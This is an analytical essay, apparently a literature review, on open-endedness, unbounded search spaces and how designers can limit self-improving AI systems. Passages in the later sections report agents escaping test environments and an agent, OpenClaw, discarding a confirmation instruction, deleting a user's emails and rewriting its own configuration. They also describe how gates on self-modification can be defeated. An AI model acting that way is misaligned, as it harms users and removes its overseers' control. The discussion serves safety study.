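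Open-endedness could require an unbounded search space only over an infinite horizon. A system that produces one artifact a minute for 30 days makes 43,200 artifacts, and a 16-bit encoding can express 65,536. The artifacts would also have to be novel and learnable, which is much harder to achieve, but enlarging the search space does not in itself make them so.

### What the paper says about search spaces

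Hughes and colleagues come closest to requiring an unbounded search space when they compare their definition with Soros and Stanley's four conditions. They call their novelty condition analogous to two of these, one of which is that the representation should not limit the potential complexity of organisms. But the analogy does not show that novelty implies this condition. They conclude that an open-ended system cannot be learned from a fixed data distribution, which is a different claim.

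They also blame POET's limits on its encoding, writing that "the key limitation on open-endedness is the environment parameterization itself". They consider POET novel because mutation produces unpredictable courses, and learnable because each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. They expect POET to plateau once the walker can solve every possible terrain. This explanation doesn't fit either version of POET very well. The original levelled off with many courses untried, and the enhanced version can generate terrain that no walker could solve.

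The paper's first example of an open-ended system, AlphaGo, has a tightly bounded domain. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, partly by playing against itself. The artifacts are its strategies at successive stages of training. It won with many moves that human experts would have thought unlikely, so its strategies were novel. They were also learnable, since players who studied them improved their results. AlphaGo still kept finding strategies that beat people who had learned from the earlier ones.

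A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, which allows fewer than 1.8 × 10<sup>172</sup> positions. AlphaGo's network also has a fixed number of weights, so at a fixed precision it can represent only finitely many strategies. Hughes and colleagues write that the constraints of the rules make the search for novel and learnable artifacts tractable, and they don't treat this finiteness as a defect. The constraints also keep AlphaGo from discovering anything outside Go, which limits its usefulness and generality, but they didn't prevent the novelty that the experts observed.

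The bounds would matter to a different observer, one that already knew perfect play. Hughes and colleagues imagine such an oracle, which judges each strategy by its results against perfect play. It would never find a strategy novel, so self-play would not be open-ended for it. Self-play would not be open-ended for an average player either, because the program's style, though novel, would at some stage become too strange to learn from. A larger board would not change either result, unless the oracle did not know perfect play on it.

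Even a strong program can leave much of a finite game unexplored. Hughes and colleagues cite work that searched for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. They take this as evidence that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage of a problem.

Foundation models are the opposite case, with an enormous space but no open-endedness. According to Hughes and colleagues, a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for any observer who can model that data. In the clearest case, a model with fixed weights keeps answering the same prompt, and each answer is independent of the others. An observer with a given history then has the same expected loss on every future answer, so later answers can't be less predictable on average. This is true even if the answers can be of any length. Hughes and colleagues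 acknowledge that developers retrain models on new data and that models respond to their context, either of which could break this argument.

| System | Artifacts | Open-ended for | What limits it, according to Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Strategies during training | People who can still learn from it | It works only in Go |
| AdA | Versions of the agent during training | A human observer, for about a month | The tasks and the size of the network |
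| POET | Courses paired with walkers | A human observer, until the plateau | The encoding of courses |
| Foundation model trained on fixed data | Its outputs | Nobody who can model the training data | The fixed distribution of the data |

Only POET's limit is purely a matter of what the encoding can express.

### Two symbols are enough

AlphaGo's search space is finite but far too large to explore fully, so AlphaGo can't show whether the definition allows a small space. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows that it does.

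A machine tosses a coin forever. Each toss is one artifact, so the search space has two members, heads and tails. The chance of heads on toss *T* is 1/2 + *k*/(*T* + 2), where the machine picked *k* at the start as either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds. The observer knows the formula but not the value of *k*. After every toss, it uses Bayes' rule to update the odds of the two values. Its *log loss* on each toss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. An observer that gives heads and tails equal probability has a log loss of 1 bit per toss.

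| Toss | Chance of heads if *k* = 0.2 | Chance of heads if *k* = 0.8 | Expected loss before any toss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.767 | 0.91830 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.95443 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.567 | 0.99498 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.508 | 0.99993 |

The coin meets the novelty condition. Whatever tosses the observer has seen, its estimate of *k* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so its predicted chance of heads gets closer to 1/2 with every later toss without reaching it. Each toss is therefore harder to predict than the one before, and the expected loss keeps rising towards 1 bit.

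The coin is also learnable. Heads is always more likely if *k* is 0.8 than if it is the other value, so each result shifts the odds between the two and lowers an observer's expected log loss on later tosses. For toss 2, the expected loss is 0.9544 bits with no history and 0.9537 bits after toss 1. The improvement is tiny, but the definition sets no minimum.

Taken literally, the definition allows a system with only two possible artifacts to be infinitely open-ended. The counting argument against finite spaces doesn't apply, because an artifact that is harder to predict counts toward open-endedness even if the system has made it before.

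Nobody would find the coin interesting for long, because there is only one bit of information to learn about it, namely which of two values *k* has. The loss rises only because the tosses get closer to pure chance. Hughes and colleagues wanted to exclude random noise, but averaging excludes only noise that stays constant, not noise that increases. They suggest that subtracting an estimate of the loss that no observer could avoid may help in practice. That would disqualify this coin, because the avoidable part of its loss shrinks as *T* grows.

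Two symbols still suffice with the correction, because another coin passes. This coin favours one side, but the observer doesn't know which. The favoured side comes up on toss *T* with probability 0.9 − 0.2/(*T* + 1), so the bias grows and later tosses depend more on which side is favoured. With no history, the avoidable loss rises from about 0.28 bits on the first toss towards 0.53 bits. The loss also rises with *T* after any fixed history, and falls as the history gets longer.

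A stricter definition could require the expected loss to grow past every limit. The strong form of the claim would then follow, at least for competent observers and log loss, because a finite search space limits their expected loss. If there are *N* possible artifacts, an observer can give each the same probability and have a loss of log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits every time, which is just under 10 bits for 1,000 artifacts. An observer whose probabilities are accurate does at least as well on average, so its expected loss can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits.

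An appendix to the 2024 paper already gives a definition this strict. The observer compresses each artifact into a string of bits, using what it has learned from earlier ones. Novelty requires that a later artifact always has a longer code, and learnability requires that an artifact's code gets shorter with every addition to the history. Code lengths are whole numbers, so a longer code is longer by at least one bit, and the codes must eventually exceed any length. With a finite set of artifacts, one of the codes is the longest, so novelty fails.

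The learnability condition is demanding too. After seeing the first artifact, the observer sees 98 more, one at a time, to reach a history of 99. The code for artifact 100 has to get shorter with each addition, so it must start with at least 98 bits.

Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under appropriate conditions. Without further conditions they are not, because no system with finitely many artifacts can meet the compression definition, but the coin with increasing noise meets the other one. The coin could meet the compression definition too if that definition used average code lengths, which can be fractions of a bit. So whether the paper's idea of open-endedness requires an infinite search space depends on a technical choice that has little to do with the argument about ASI.

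Other definitions are just as sensitive to wording. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes open-ended evolution as the ongoing production of adaptive novelty "without an intrinsic upper bound on diversity or complexity". This definition includes unboundedness, although the paper also notes that some researchers define open-endedness by variety and others by complexity. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) calls a process open-ended if the set of predicates, the concepts that describe what an individual knows to be possible, gains a new member at the next step. The set must grow without limit if the individual never drops a predicate, but if old ones can drop out, switching back and forth between two would satisfy the definition.

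### Information that improves performance

The coin illustrates Zhu and Van Roy's objection, in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent can get better at anything. Their own definition counts only the information an agent needs to earn more reward.

They work with *bandits*, a simple class of decision problems named after slot machines. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, which may include random noise. The rewards depend on facts about the environment that the agent does not know at the start. The *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward is the least information about those facts that would let the agent achieve that reward on average.

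Suppose there are eight levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. Picking one at random gives an average reward of 1/8 and requires no information. Getting the reward every time requires knowing the right lever, which is 3 bits of information. An average reward of 1/2 requires only about 0.6 bits.

Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of an agent's performance in each round and average it over all rounds so far. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Such an agent keeps learning useful things at a steady rate indefinitely.

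No bandit with a finite number of actions can meet this definition. Naming one of 1,000 actions takes less than 10 bits, so no choice among them can use more than 10 bits of information. The agent may learn much more than it can use. For example, if an action's reward is an exact decimal number without noise, a single try reveals all its digits, which is an infinite amount of information, but the agent doesn't need most of it to choose an action.

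Infinitely many actions aren't enough either. Suppose the average rewards of the actions are independent draws from the same distribution, so that trying one action gives no information about the others. After *T* rounds, the agent has tried at most *T* actions. Identifying the best of them takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *T* bits, or about 20 bits after a million rounds, even if the rewards have no upper limit. The agent can always find a better action by luck, but the actions have no structure that would let it build on what it has found.

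Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended bandit, the *insatiable linear bandit*. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches in an infinite row. The reward is the sum of those switches' effects, plus noise. Each effect is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so turning on an unfamiliar switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, but about 16% of switches raise it. An agent that knew the first 1,000 effects exactly could turn on the good ones and earn about 83 per round on average. To earn more, it has to learn about more switches, and each extra unit of reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information.

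| Bandit | Actions | Limit on the average bit-equivalent after *T* rounds | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 levers | 1,000 | 10 bits | No |
| Independent levers | Infinitely many | log<sub>2</sub> *T* bits | No |
| Only the first 1,000 switches | 2<sup>1,000</sup> | 1,000 bits | No |
| All the switches | Infinitely many | Proportional to *T* | Yes |

The two infinite cases differ in that the agent can combine switches. What it learns about one switch remains useful when it adds another, whereas a newly discovered lever only replaces the one the agent preferred before. Sayama argued for letting entities combine because of the size of the resulting space. Here both spaces are infinite but only one is open-ended, so size cannot explain the difference.

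The agent also needs a suitable method for choosing actions, and Thompson sampling, a standard one, fails here. Under this method, the agent draws a random guess at the unknown effects, weighted by what it has learned, and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. When there are infinitely many untried switches, infinitely many look beneficial in any such guess. The agent would have to turn them all on, which isn't a valid action. Limiting it to a large finite number of switches doesn't solve the problem. It then turns on about 16% of the untried switches, each with an average effect of −1, and so loses about 159 per round for every 1,000 untried switches. As the limit rises, the expected reward falls without bound.

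If the limit stays fixed at *M* switches, the average bit-equivalent cannot exceed *M* bits. The agent can instead start with a few switches and consider more as the run continues. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this works if the agent divides the run into periods, each twice as long as the last, and increases the number of switches roughly in proportion. Widening its search gradually let the agent benefit from an unbounded space, which had harmed an agent that tried to use all of it at once.

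This is the best formal support for the strong form of the claim, because the proof excludes every finite set of actions. But the proof concerns the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. In a million rounds, the successful method considers fewer than 500,000 switches. Removing all the others would leave that run unchanged, even though the bandit would no longer be open-ended under the definition.

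The proof also covers only bandits, where nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. An agent that writes text one letter at a time has only a few actions, but it can write texts of any length. Zhu and Van Roy name environments with lasting states as an important next step. Until someone extends the proof to such environments, we can infer little from the result for finite action sets about a system whose artifacts consist of long sequences of actions.

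They also show that the rewards don't have to be unbounded. In a variant, a logistic function maps every reward to a value between 0 and 1. The agent can always get closer to 1, and by their formula, each halving of the remaining distance raises the minimum information required by 2 bits. An agent may therefore still be learning after its score seems to have levelled off, which is another reason for caution about AdA's plateau.

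### A succession of limited systems

Some researchers emphasize changing the space rather than starting with a large one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a fixed dynamical system stays within a predefined space of possibilities, no matter how many paths it can take through that space. In this view, strong open-endedness requires a system to change the rules that determine which states it can reach.

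In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, a theoretical preprint from October 2026, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues develop a similar idea at length. They hold that no single space has to be unbounded, but that the succession of spaces must have no limit, with each new space built when the previous one is exhausted. Their argument is untested, and most of them belong to a company called GaiaLogic.

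The argument starts from the idea that a purpose determines which signals count as relevant data. It also assumes that more data never makes performance worse and that performance has an upper limit. With a fixed purpose, performance must then approach a ceiling that extra computing power can't raise. If every new purpose is a logical combination of a finite set of old ones, switching among purposes helps only for a while, because there are finitely many combinations.

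The mathematics is correct, but a system can keep learning as it approaches a ceiling. In Zhu and Van Roy's bounded variant, the score also approaches a limit, and each further improvement requires new information. Hegelich and colleagues treat a system as saturated once it is within a chosen distance of its ceiling. The remaining improvement may be too small to matter, depending on the task.

Hegelich and colleagues use formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them, for the succession of spaces. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding such a statement, or its negation, as an axiom produces a stronger system with undecidable statements of its own, and this can be repeated forever. Hegelich and colleagues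 acknowledge that the sequence doesn't have to continue, and that a reader may not see any progress from one system to the next.

Statements in each of these systems can be any length, so the space of expressible statements is unbounded from the start. Each system is limited by which questions its axioms can settle. The example supports the view that an expressive language isn't enough more strongly than the view that each space can be bounded.

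Their main theorem concerns a closed architecture, which has a fixed description, a fixed computable rule for moving from one state to the next, and a fixed starting point. The proof uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given object. A program can reproduce the first *n* stages by simulating the architecture, so it needs only the architecture's description and the number *n*, which takes about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. If every new stage added at least one bit that no program could derive from the earlier stages, the history would contain at least *n* bits. For large enough *n*, that is more than the length of the program that produces the history, which is a contradiction, so a closed architecture can't keep adding such information.

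The theorem depends on the assumption that open-ended intelligence involves this kind of novelty. Hegelich and colleagues grant that a short program, such as a pseudorandom number generator, can generate boundless apparent complexity. The generator's numbers look random but follow from a fixed rule, and an observer who couldn't work out the rule might keep finding them novel. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that takes in new data or true randomness from outside, because that system isn't closed.

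The contradiction may also take a very long time to appear. If the architecture's description has a billion bits and every stage adds one bit, there is room for roughly a billion stages, which would take more than 30 years at one stage per second.

### From superhuman ability to open-endedness

The argument about ASI still depends on its unstated third step. Being better than every human at a wide range of tasks describes a system's abilities at one time, so a system could in principle reach that level and then stop learning. Hughes and colleagues similarly admit that if one of Clune's AI-generating algorithms only had to produce a machine that could pass for human in conversation, it would not need to produce anything new after it succeeded. They also accept that any future ASI will have learned from a finite amount of data, and claim only that nobody could efficiently collect it all beforehand.

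A defender can reply that research is one of the tasks, and that a system that had stopped learning would eventually fall behind people as they went on making discoveries. This is reasonable, but it requires the system only to discover things at least as well as people do, for as long as people continue. Over any given period, finite open-endedness is enough, and the search space needs to contain only the discoveries the system has to make in that time.

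Another difficulty is the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers, and conclude that progress towards ASI requires systems that are open-ended for humans. But they also say that a superhuman system remains open-ended for people only while people can learn from it. If its work became too advanced for people to learn from, the system would still be superhuman but no longer open-ended for them, which contradicts the claim that any ASI must be open-ended.

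The definition permits choosing a more capable observer, such as another AI or the system itself, but the argument then no longer establishes that people could learn from the results. The alternative is to build the system to keep explaining its work to people, as Hughes and colleagues recommend. Human memory and attention then limit how long it can remain open-ended. Someone who looked at one artifact a minute, day and night for 80 years, would see about 42 million, fewer than 26 bits can encode. They would lose the ability to learn from new artifacts long before the system ran out of them in a large finite space.

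A stronger definition of open-endedness would tie it more closely to unbounded spaces but less closely to superhuman ability. Under Zhu and Van Roy's definition, a bandit must have infinitely many actions to be open-ended. But outperforming every human at a given set of tasks takes only a finite amount of information, because people have only a finite amount. To conclude that ASI needs an unbounded search space, one would have to show that it must keep improving forever, which superhuman ability alone doesn't imply.

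## Whether an unbounded search space can be kept within a designer's limits

Even if superhuman AI doesn't need an unbounded search space, a developer may want one to postpone the plateau, and may also want guarantees about what the system will never do. People who think these aims conflict usually doubt that anyone can steer an open-ended system towards chosen results or predict what it will produce. Ruling out some artifacts is a weaker requirement, and a designer may be able to meet it without being able to steer the system or predict its output.

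### Why control and creativity seem to conflict

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the conflict to the designer's indirect influence over an open-ended system. The designer starts with an *ideal objective*, which is what they really want, including safety. They turn it into *explicit incentives*, the pressures that the algorithm applies. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents have *agent incentives* of their own. Each step can introduce a mismatch. In ordinary machine learning, the first step is direct, because someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is only a guess about which pressures will eventually produce the desired result.

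Ecoffet and colleagues' main example treats biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that objective, yet evolution produced people. Human desires differ in turn from that incentive. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues see benefits as well as harm in this mismatch. They note that people can question their inherited desires, and they think nearly everything of moral worth came from pursuing something other than reproduction. Much safety research tries to close such gaps between incentives, which could also remove what makes the search valuable.

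This argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on the size of the search space. The original POET had maximum values for its obstacles, yet its designers still couldn't foresee the gaits it produced. The paper's historical cases are also mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, whereas cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve.

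Most of the remedies Ecoffet and colleagues propose are experiments. One is to run a search, continue several copies from the same point with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. Another is to train a controller that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and learns which explicit incentives achieve it. Models of human preferences could take over some of the selection, since people can't judge every candidate. Researchers would also need automatic ways to interpret agents, because a search may produce network designs for which no analysis tools exist.

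Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, because the novelty condition requires artifacts that are ever harder to predict. One artifact may look safe because its estimated harm is below some threshold, while a later one exceeds it. They conclude that no single inspection can certify such a system, and that safety has to cover all its future output.

Under the definition, the observer's uncertainty does grow, but that doesn't mean the system will cause harm. The coin whose tosses drift towards pure chance meets both conditions of the definition, yet it can only produce heads or tails. An observer can be unsure which artifact comes next and still know exactly which artifacts are impossible. The argument is stronger against safeguards that judge artifacts one at a time, because a judge that learned from early artifacts may misjudge later ones.

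Sheth and colleagues also describe a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They cite OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This example shows growth outpacing security, but nobody measured novelty, so it can't establish a three-way trade-off. The trilemma is also too strong as a general law, because POET's new transfer rule reached the same levels of difficulty with about 20% less computation without changing any limits. Such a trade-off could hold only for systems with no such inefficiencies left.

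The constraints that Sheth and colleagues propose differ in what they guarantee. One confines exploration to a neighbourhood of behaviour that people already know to be safe. A fixed neighbourhood excludes everything outside it. Another is a complexity budget, which limits how much successive artifacts may differ so that people can keep up. A budget for each step excludes nothing in the long run. For example, the original POET raised the upper limit of its stump heights by at most 0.2 per mutation, and 23 mutations were enough to raise that limit from its initial value to the maximum of 5. A safe neighbourhood that grows whenever the system finds another safe behaviour has the same weakness. Sheth and colleagues also suggest rules that apply in every context, with language models checking compliance, and safety tests that continue throughout a run.

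Hughes and colleagues describe what can go wrong as knowledge passes between people and an open-ended system. The system may create something with harmful uses. People may not understand its creations well enough to oversee it, and even if they do, it often has no explicit objective that they could adjust. Society may react too slowly, and components that are safe separately may cause harm together. Hughes and colleagues suggest guarding against harmful creations with reinforcement learning methods that avoid dangerous actions during exploration or penalise side effects. To help people steer the system, they suggest using human feedback and having the system show its users surprising and possibly important artifacts. They doubt that anyone can foresee every failure, so they also want safety measures that get stronger as new failures appear.

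They call it an open problem to direct such a system while keeping it open-ended, but they don't say it is impossible. They also see some benefit in control, because an undirected search of all proteins or all mathematics could spend its time on useless proteins and obscure theorems.

### A formal version of the conflict

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) provides the strongest formal support for a direct conflict. It studies deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states. A system is *adapted* when a short program can recover a description of the environment from the system's state. One of the paper's complexity measures is *sophistication*, which counts only the structured part of an object's shortest description, not the random part, so a row of zeros and a random string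 both score low. *Strong open-ended evolution*, as the paper defines it, requires complexity to keep reaching new highs without large drops.

Suppose an algorithm could list the times at which the system is adapted. The millionth such time could then be described by the algorithm and the number one million. The algorithm has a fixed length and contains all the structure in this description, and the number is just an index. Infinitely many indexes look random, so infinitely many of the listed times have almost no structure beyond that of the algorithm. The states at those times are just as simple, so complexity repeatedly drops. Strong open-ended evolution is therefore possible only if no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted.

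A designer of such a system could never have a general method for predicting when it will succeed. But the theorem covers only that question, and other facts about the system can be easy to establish. For example, a designer can take any system whose states are strings of bits and replace every 1 with 10. No state then contains two 1s in a row, which excludes all but about one in 1.4 billion strings of 100 bits. A short program can reverse the replacement, so the states keep all their structure. The designer knows before the run that no state will ever break this rule. The theorem also assumes infinitely many states, so it doesn't apply directly to any real computer.

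### Unbounded does not mean unrestricted

An unbounded search space can also stay within a designer's limits when it contains artifacts that somebody might want. Suppose a designer wants landscapes no higher than 5 units. The encoding starts with two flat landscapes, one at height 0 and one at height 5, and has two operations. One averages two landscapes point by point, and the other squeezes two landscapes to half their length and joins them end to end. Neither operation can produce a height outside the range 0 to 5, so no combination of them can. But enough of these operations can approximate any continuous landscape in that range as closely as anyone likes. The search space is unbounded because it has no most detailed landscape, and every landscape in it meets the height limit without anyone having to check.

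A designer can restrict programs in a similar way. Banning all but a few libraries still leaves infinitely many programs, and a language needs very few basic instructions to be Turing complete.

An unbounded search space can logically have exact limits, but those limits may leave little interesting novelty. With a limit on landscape height, for example, a system could keep generating new landscapes forever and still run out of new challenges for a walker. A ban on libraries might remove only dangerous programs, or it might remove the only practical way to build something useful. Both the restricted and unrestricted spaces are infinite, so comparing their sizes doesn't show how much interesting novelty a limit removes.

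### Stepping stones in forbidden regions

The main objection to forbidding part of a search space is that the forbidden part may contain stepping stones. An artifact with no value in itself may be the only route to a valuable one that the rules allow. This risk is especially high in open-ended search, because stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to, so a designer can't tell which ones to allow.

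There is good evidence that search sometimes depends on indirect routes. POET's walkers needed transfers between courses to solve the hardest ones, which Hughes and colleagues cite as an empirical example of stepping stones. A rule against any decline in score would also have cut off the lineage that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. These results make it reasonable to worry that a safety limit could block such routes, but they don't measure how much a limit would hinder the search, because nobody had forbidden the regions these routes passed through.

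How much a restriction hinders the search probably depends on how the encoding connects its artifacts. In the original POET, mutation changed the upper end of the range of gap widths by 0.4 at a time. If the designers had banned any course whose upper end lay between 3 and 4 units, no single mutation could have crossed the banned range, so the search could not have reached wider gaps even though the rules allowed them. Enhanced POET's landscape networks can change a whole course in one mutation, so a search using them might get past the same ban. A more expressive encoding could therefore make some restrictions hinder the search less, because it offers more ways around them. No published run of either version tested this.

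Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a suitable test in 2020, called *selective discovery*. The search receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches, and must find very good solutions for the wanted ones without ever discovering a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one. A simpler version asks for as many new robot behaviours as possible without evaluating any that crashes into a wall. They described these benchmarks but did not run them. To measure how much a ban reduces novelty, researchers would also need a matched run with no forbidden region, and runs with several different forbidden regions, since banning a dead end would not reduce novelty.

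### Limits on encoding, evaluation, execution and effects

A designer can restrict what the system can describe, which artifacts it keeps, what they can do while running, or what happens to them afterwards. These limits give different guarantees.

| Limit on | What it excludes | Can anyone check compliance before a run? | Cost in novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Artifacts that the format can't describe | Yes, if the limit concerns form, such as a maximum height | All excluded artifacts, and any others reachable only through them |
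| Evaluator | Artifacts that fail a test, as parents of later ones | Only the test itself, because the artifacts don't exist yet | Depends on how many useful artifacts the test rejects |
| Execution | Long runs, heavy use of memory, access to files or networks | Largely, since the same restrictions apply to every artifact | Artifacts that need more time or outside data |
| Effects | Release or real-world use without approval | No, someone has to judge each artifact before its release | Little within the search, but the system learns nothing from the uses it can't try |

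An evaluator usually acts too late to prevent harm during the test. If a robot controller might break the robot, the designer needs a prediction or a simulator to reject it without running it on the robot. An evaluator can also reject good candidates, as OMNI-EPIC's interest filter might reject a strange but useful task. But strictness isn't always harmful, since evolution also stagnated in Soros, Cheney and Stanley's experiments when the minimal criterion was fully relaxed.

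A designer can limit execution without understanding the artifacts. A computer with no network connection can't send anything over a network, whatever program it runs. But the restriction has to hold in practice. AI agents under test in 2026 acted outside their intended environments, as Anthropic disclosed in July and OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Those agents were not open-ended search systems.

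Isolation also conflicts with Taylor's suggestion to enrich artificial worlds by giving them access to the outside world. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites Hector Zenil's theoretical argument that language models training on their own output can't improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or acquire a way to build symbolic models. If he is right, a sealed system of this kind will eventually stop improving even with an unbounded encoding. People could keep supplying some outside information by selecting data and copying it in, without letting the system act on the network, but the data would contain only what they thought to include.

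Any of these limits is weaker if the system can change or lose it. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which OpenClaw had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent dropped the instruction when it compressed its full working memory, then began deleting the user's emails. In another case, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A file permission that the agent couldn't alter would have been a firmer limit than an instruction in its memory.

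### When code replaces numbers

In the original POET, anyone could read the maximum stump height directly from the encoding. With code, the text of a program may reveal little about what it will do. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, regardless of how it is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure that always finishes can answer the question correctly for every program.

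*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. If the courses are programs, a designer might want a procedure that decides whether a program ever draws a gap wider than 10 units. For any other program and input, the designer could write a course program that first runs that program on that input, and then draws a gap of 12 units. The course program draws the gap only if the other program finishes. The designer's procedure could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

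Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, so it doesn't prevent anyone from checking the program's length or which libraries its text mentions. It also doesn't prevent anyone from checking whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input, because one can run it for that many steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes earlier work that used the theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained. He finds that the theorem can't in general settle questions about such traits, so deciding them may be possible. Containment, for instance, may depend on the machine's wiring as much as on its program.

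The theorem also demands a correct answer for every program. A designer who is willing to reject some harmless programs has several options.

One way to keep an unbounded search space within a designer's limits is to use a conservative filter, which accepts only programs that it can show to be safe. For example, it might reject any Python program that mentions a library outside an approved list. But a Python program can also assemble a library's name while running and then load that library, so the filter has to reject every program that loads libraries this way, including harmless ones.

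A designer can also restrict the language in which systems are described. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems from a finite set of components with a proven property, using only operations that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems, all of which have the property. The landscape encoding with two operations works the same way. The drawback is that some acceptable systems can't be described in the language. For example, if every program in a language is certain to finish, the language can't express everything that finishing programs can compute.

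A time limit makes many questions about a program decidable. If the program accepts inputs of *L* bits and always stops within a fixed time, a checker can run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this may take far too long, as it would at 100 bits. A time limit also rejects slow programs that would have done something useful.

Melo and colleagues consider it more practical to filter a program's output than to verify the program. If a judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts. This is easy for a height limit, since the simulator can replace any height above 5 with 5, whatever code produced it. The designer then needs only a time limit to make sure there is an output, and doesn't have to prove anything about the code. Designers can therefore still enforce numerical limits on the finished artifact when the system searches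 over code instead of numbers.

Filtering is much harder when the limit concerns harm, because someone has to write the judge that decides what is harmful. Filtering may also miss harm that arises from a series of individually acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that always stops can become part of an agent that runs in a loop and may never stop. They suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps, which restores decidability but rules out a search that runs forever. A designer could still restart the search with a new step limit, which would let people inspect it between runs.

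### Gates for systems that change themselves

A self-modifying system needs a *gate*, an automatic test that accepts or rejects each proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if programs may run for any length of time, no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, one can construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well enough to be an improvement if the gate rejects it.

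They note that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extend it to gates that developers might hope are exempt. A gate that makes random choices also fails if it has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Hiding the gate's code makes a harmful proposal harder to construct, but one still exists. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement never accepts a bad change if its proof rules are sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

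Guarantees return when the designer limits both the time for each test and the number of proposals, since the gate can then test every proposal in full. But they apply only to the score that the gate measures within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs that each attempt a fixed set of tasks. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Program | Solved within the time limit | Solved later | Failed | Measured score | True score |
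|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every update passes the gate because the measured score rises, while the true score falls by half. No program in the series tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed time limit for routine tests and an occasional test with a longer one, which would reveal the lost abilities. Open-ended systems may need this more than most, since they are meant to run for a long time and small losses at each step can add up.

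Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a reason for limits that is unrelated to danger. They measure the *capacity* of a family of predictors, which, for yes-or-no predictions, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 9 in one variable can do this with 10 examples, so a perfect fit to 10 examples is no evidence that the polynomial will predict the next one. An agent that keeps raising the degree because each increase improves the fit can end up unable to learn from the data it has.

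They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps the standard guarantees of learning from examples if and only if the capacity of everything it can reach stays below a common limit. Their *Two-Gate* rule therefore accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap. The cap depends on the amount of data, so it could rise as data accumulate. Zhu and Van Roy's successful bandit agent also worked with a limited set of actions at a time and kept enlarging it. This suggests that a designer could limit the search space at each stage without setting a permanent ceiling. However, the proof assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, but an open-ended system that invents its own tasks keeps changing the source of its data.

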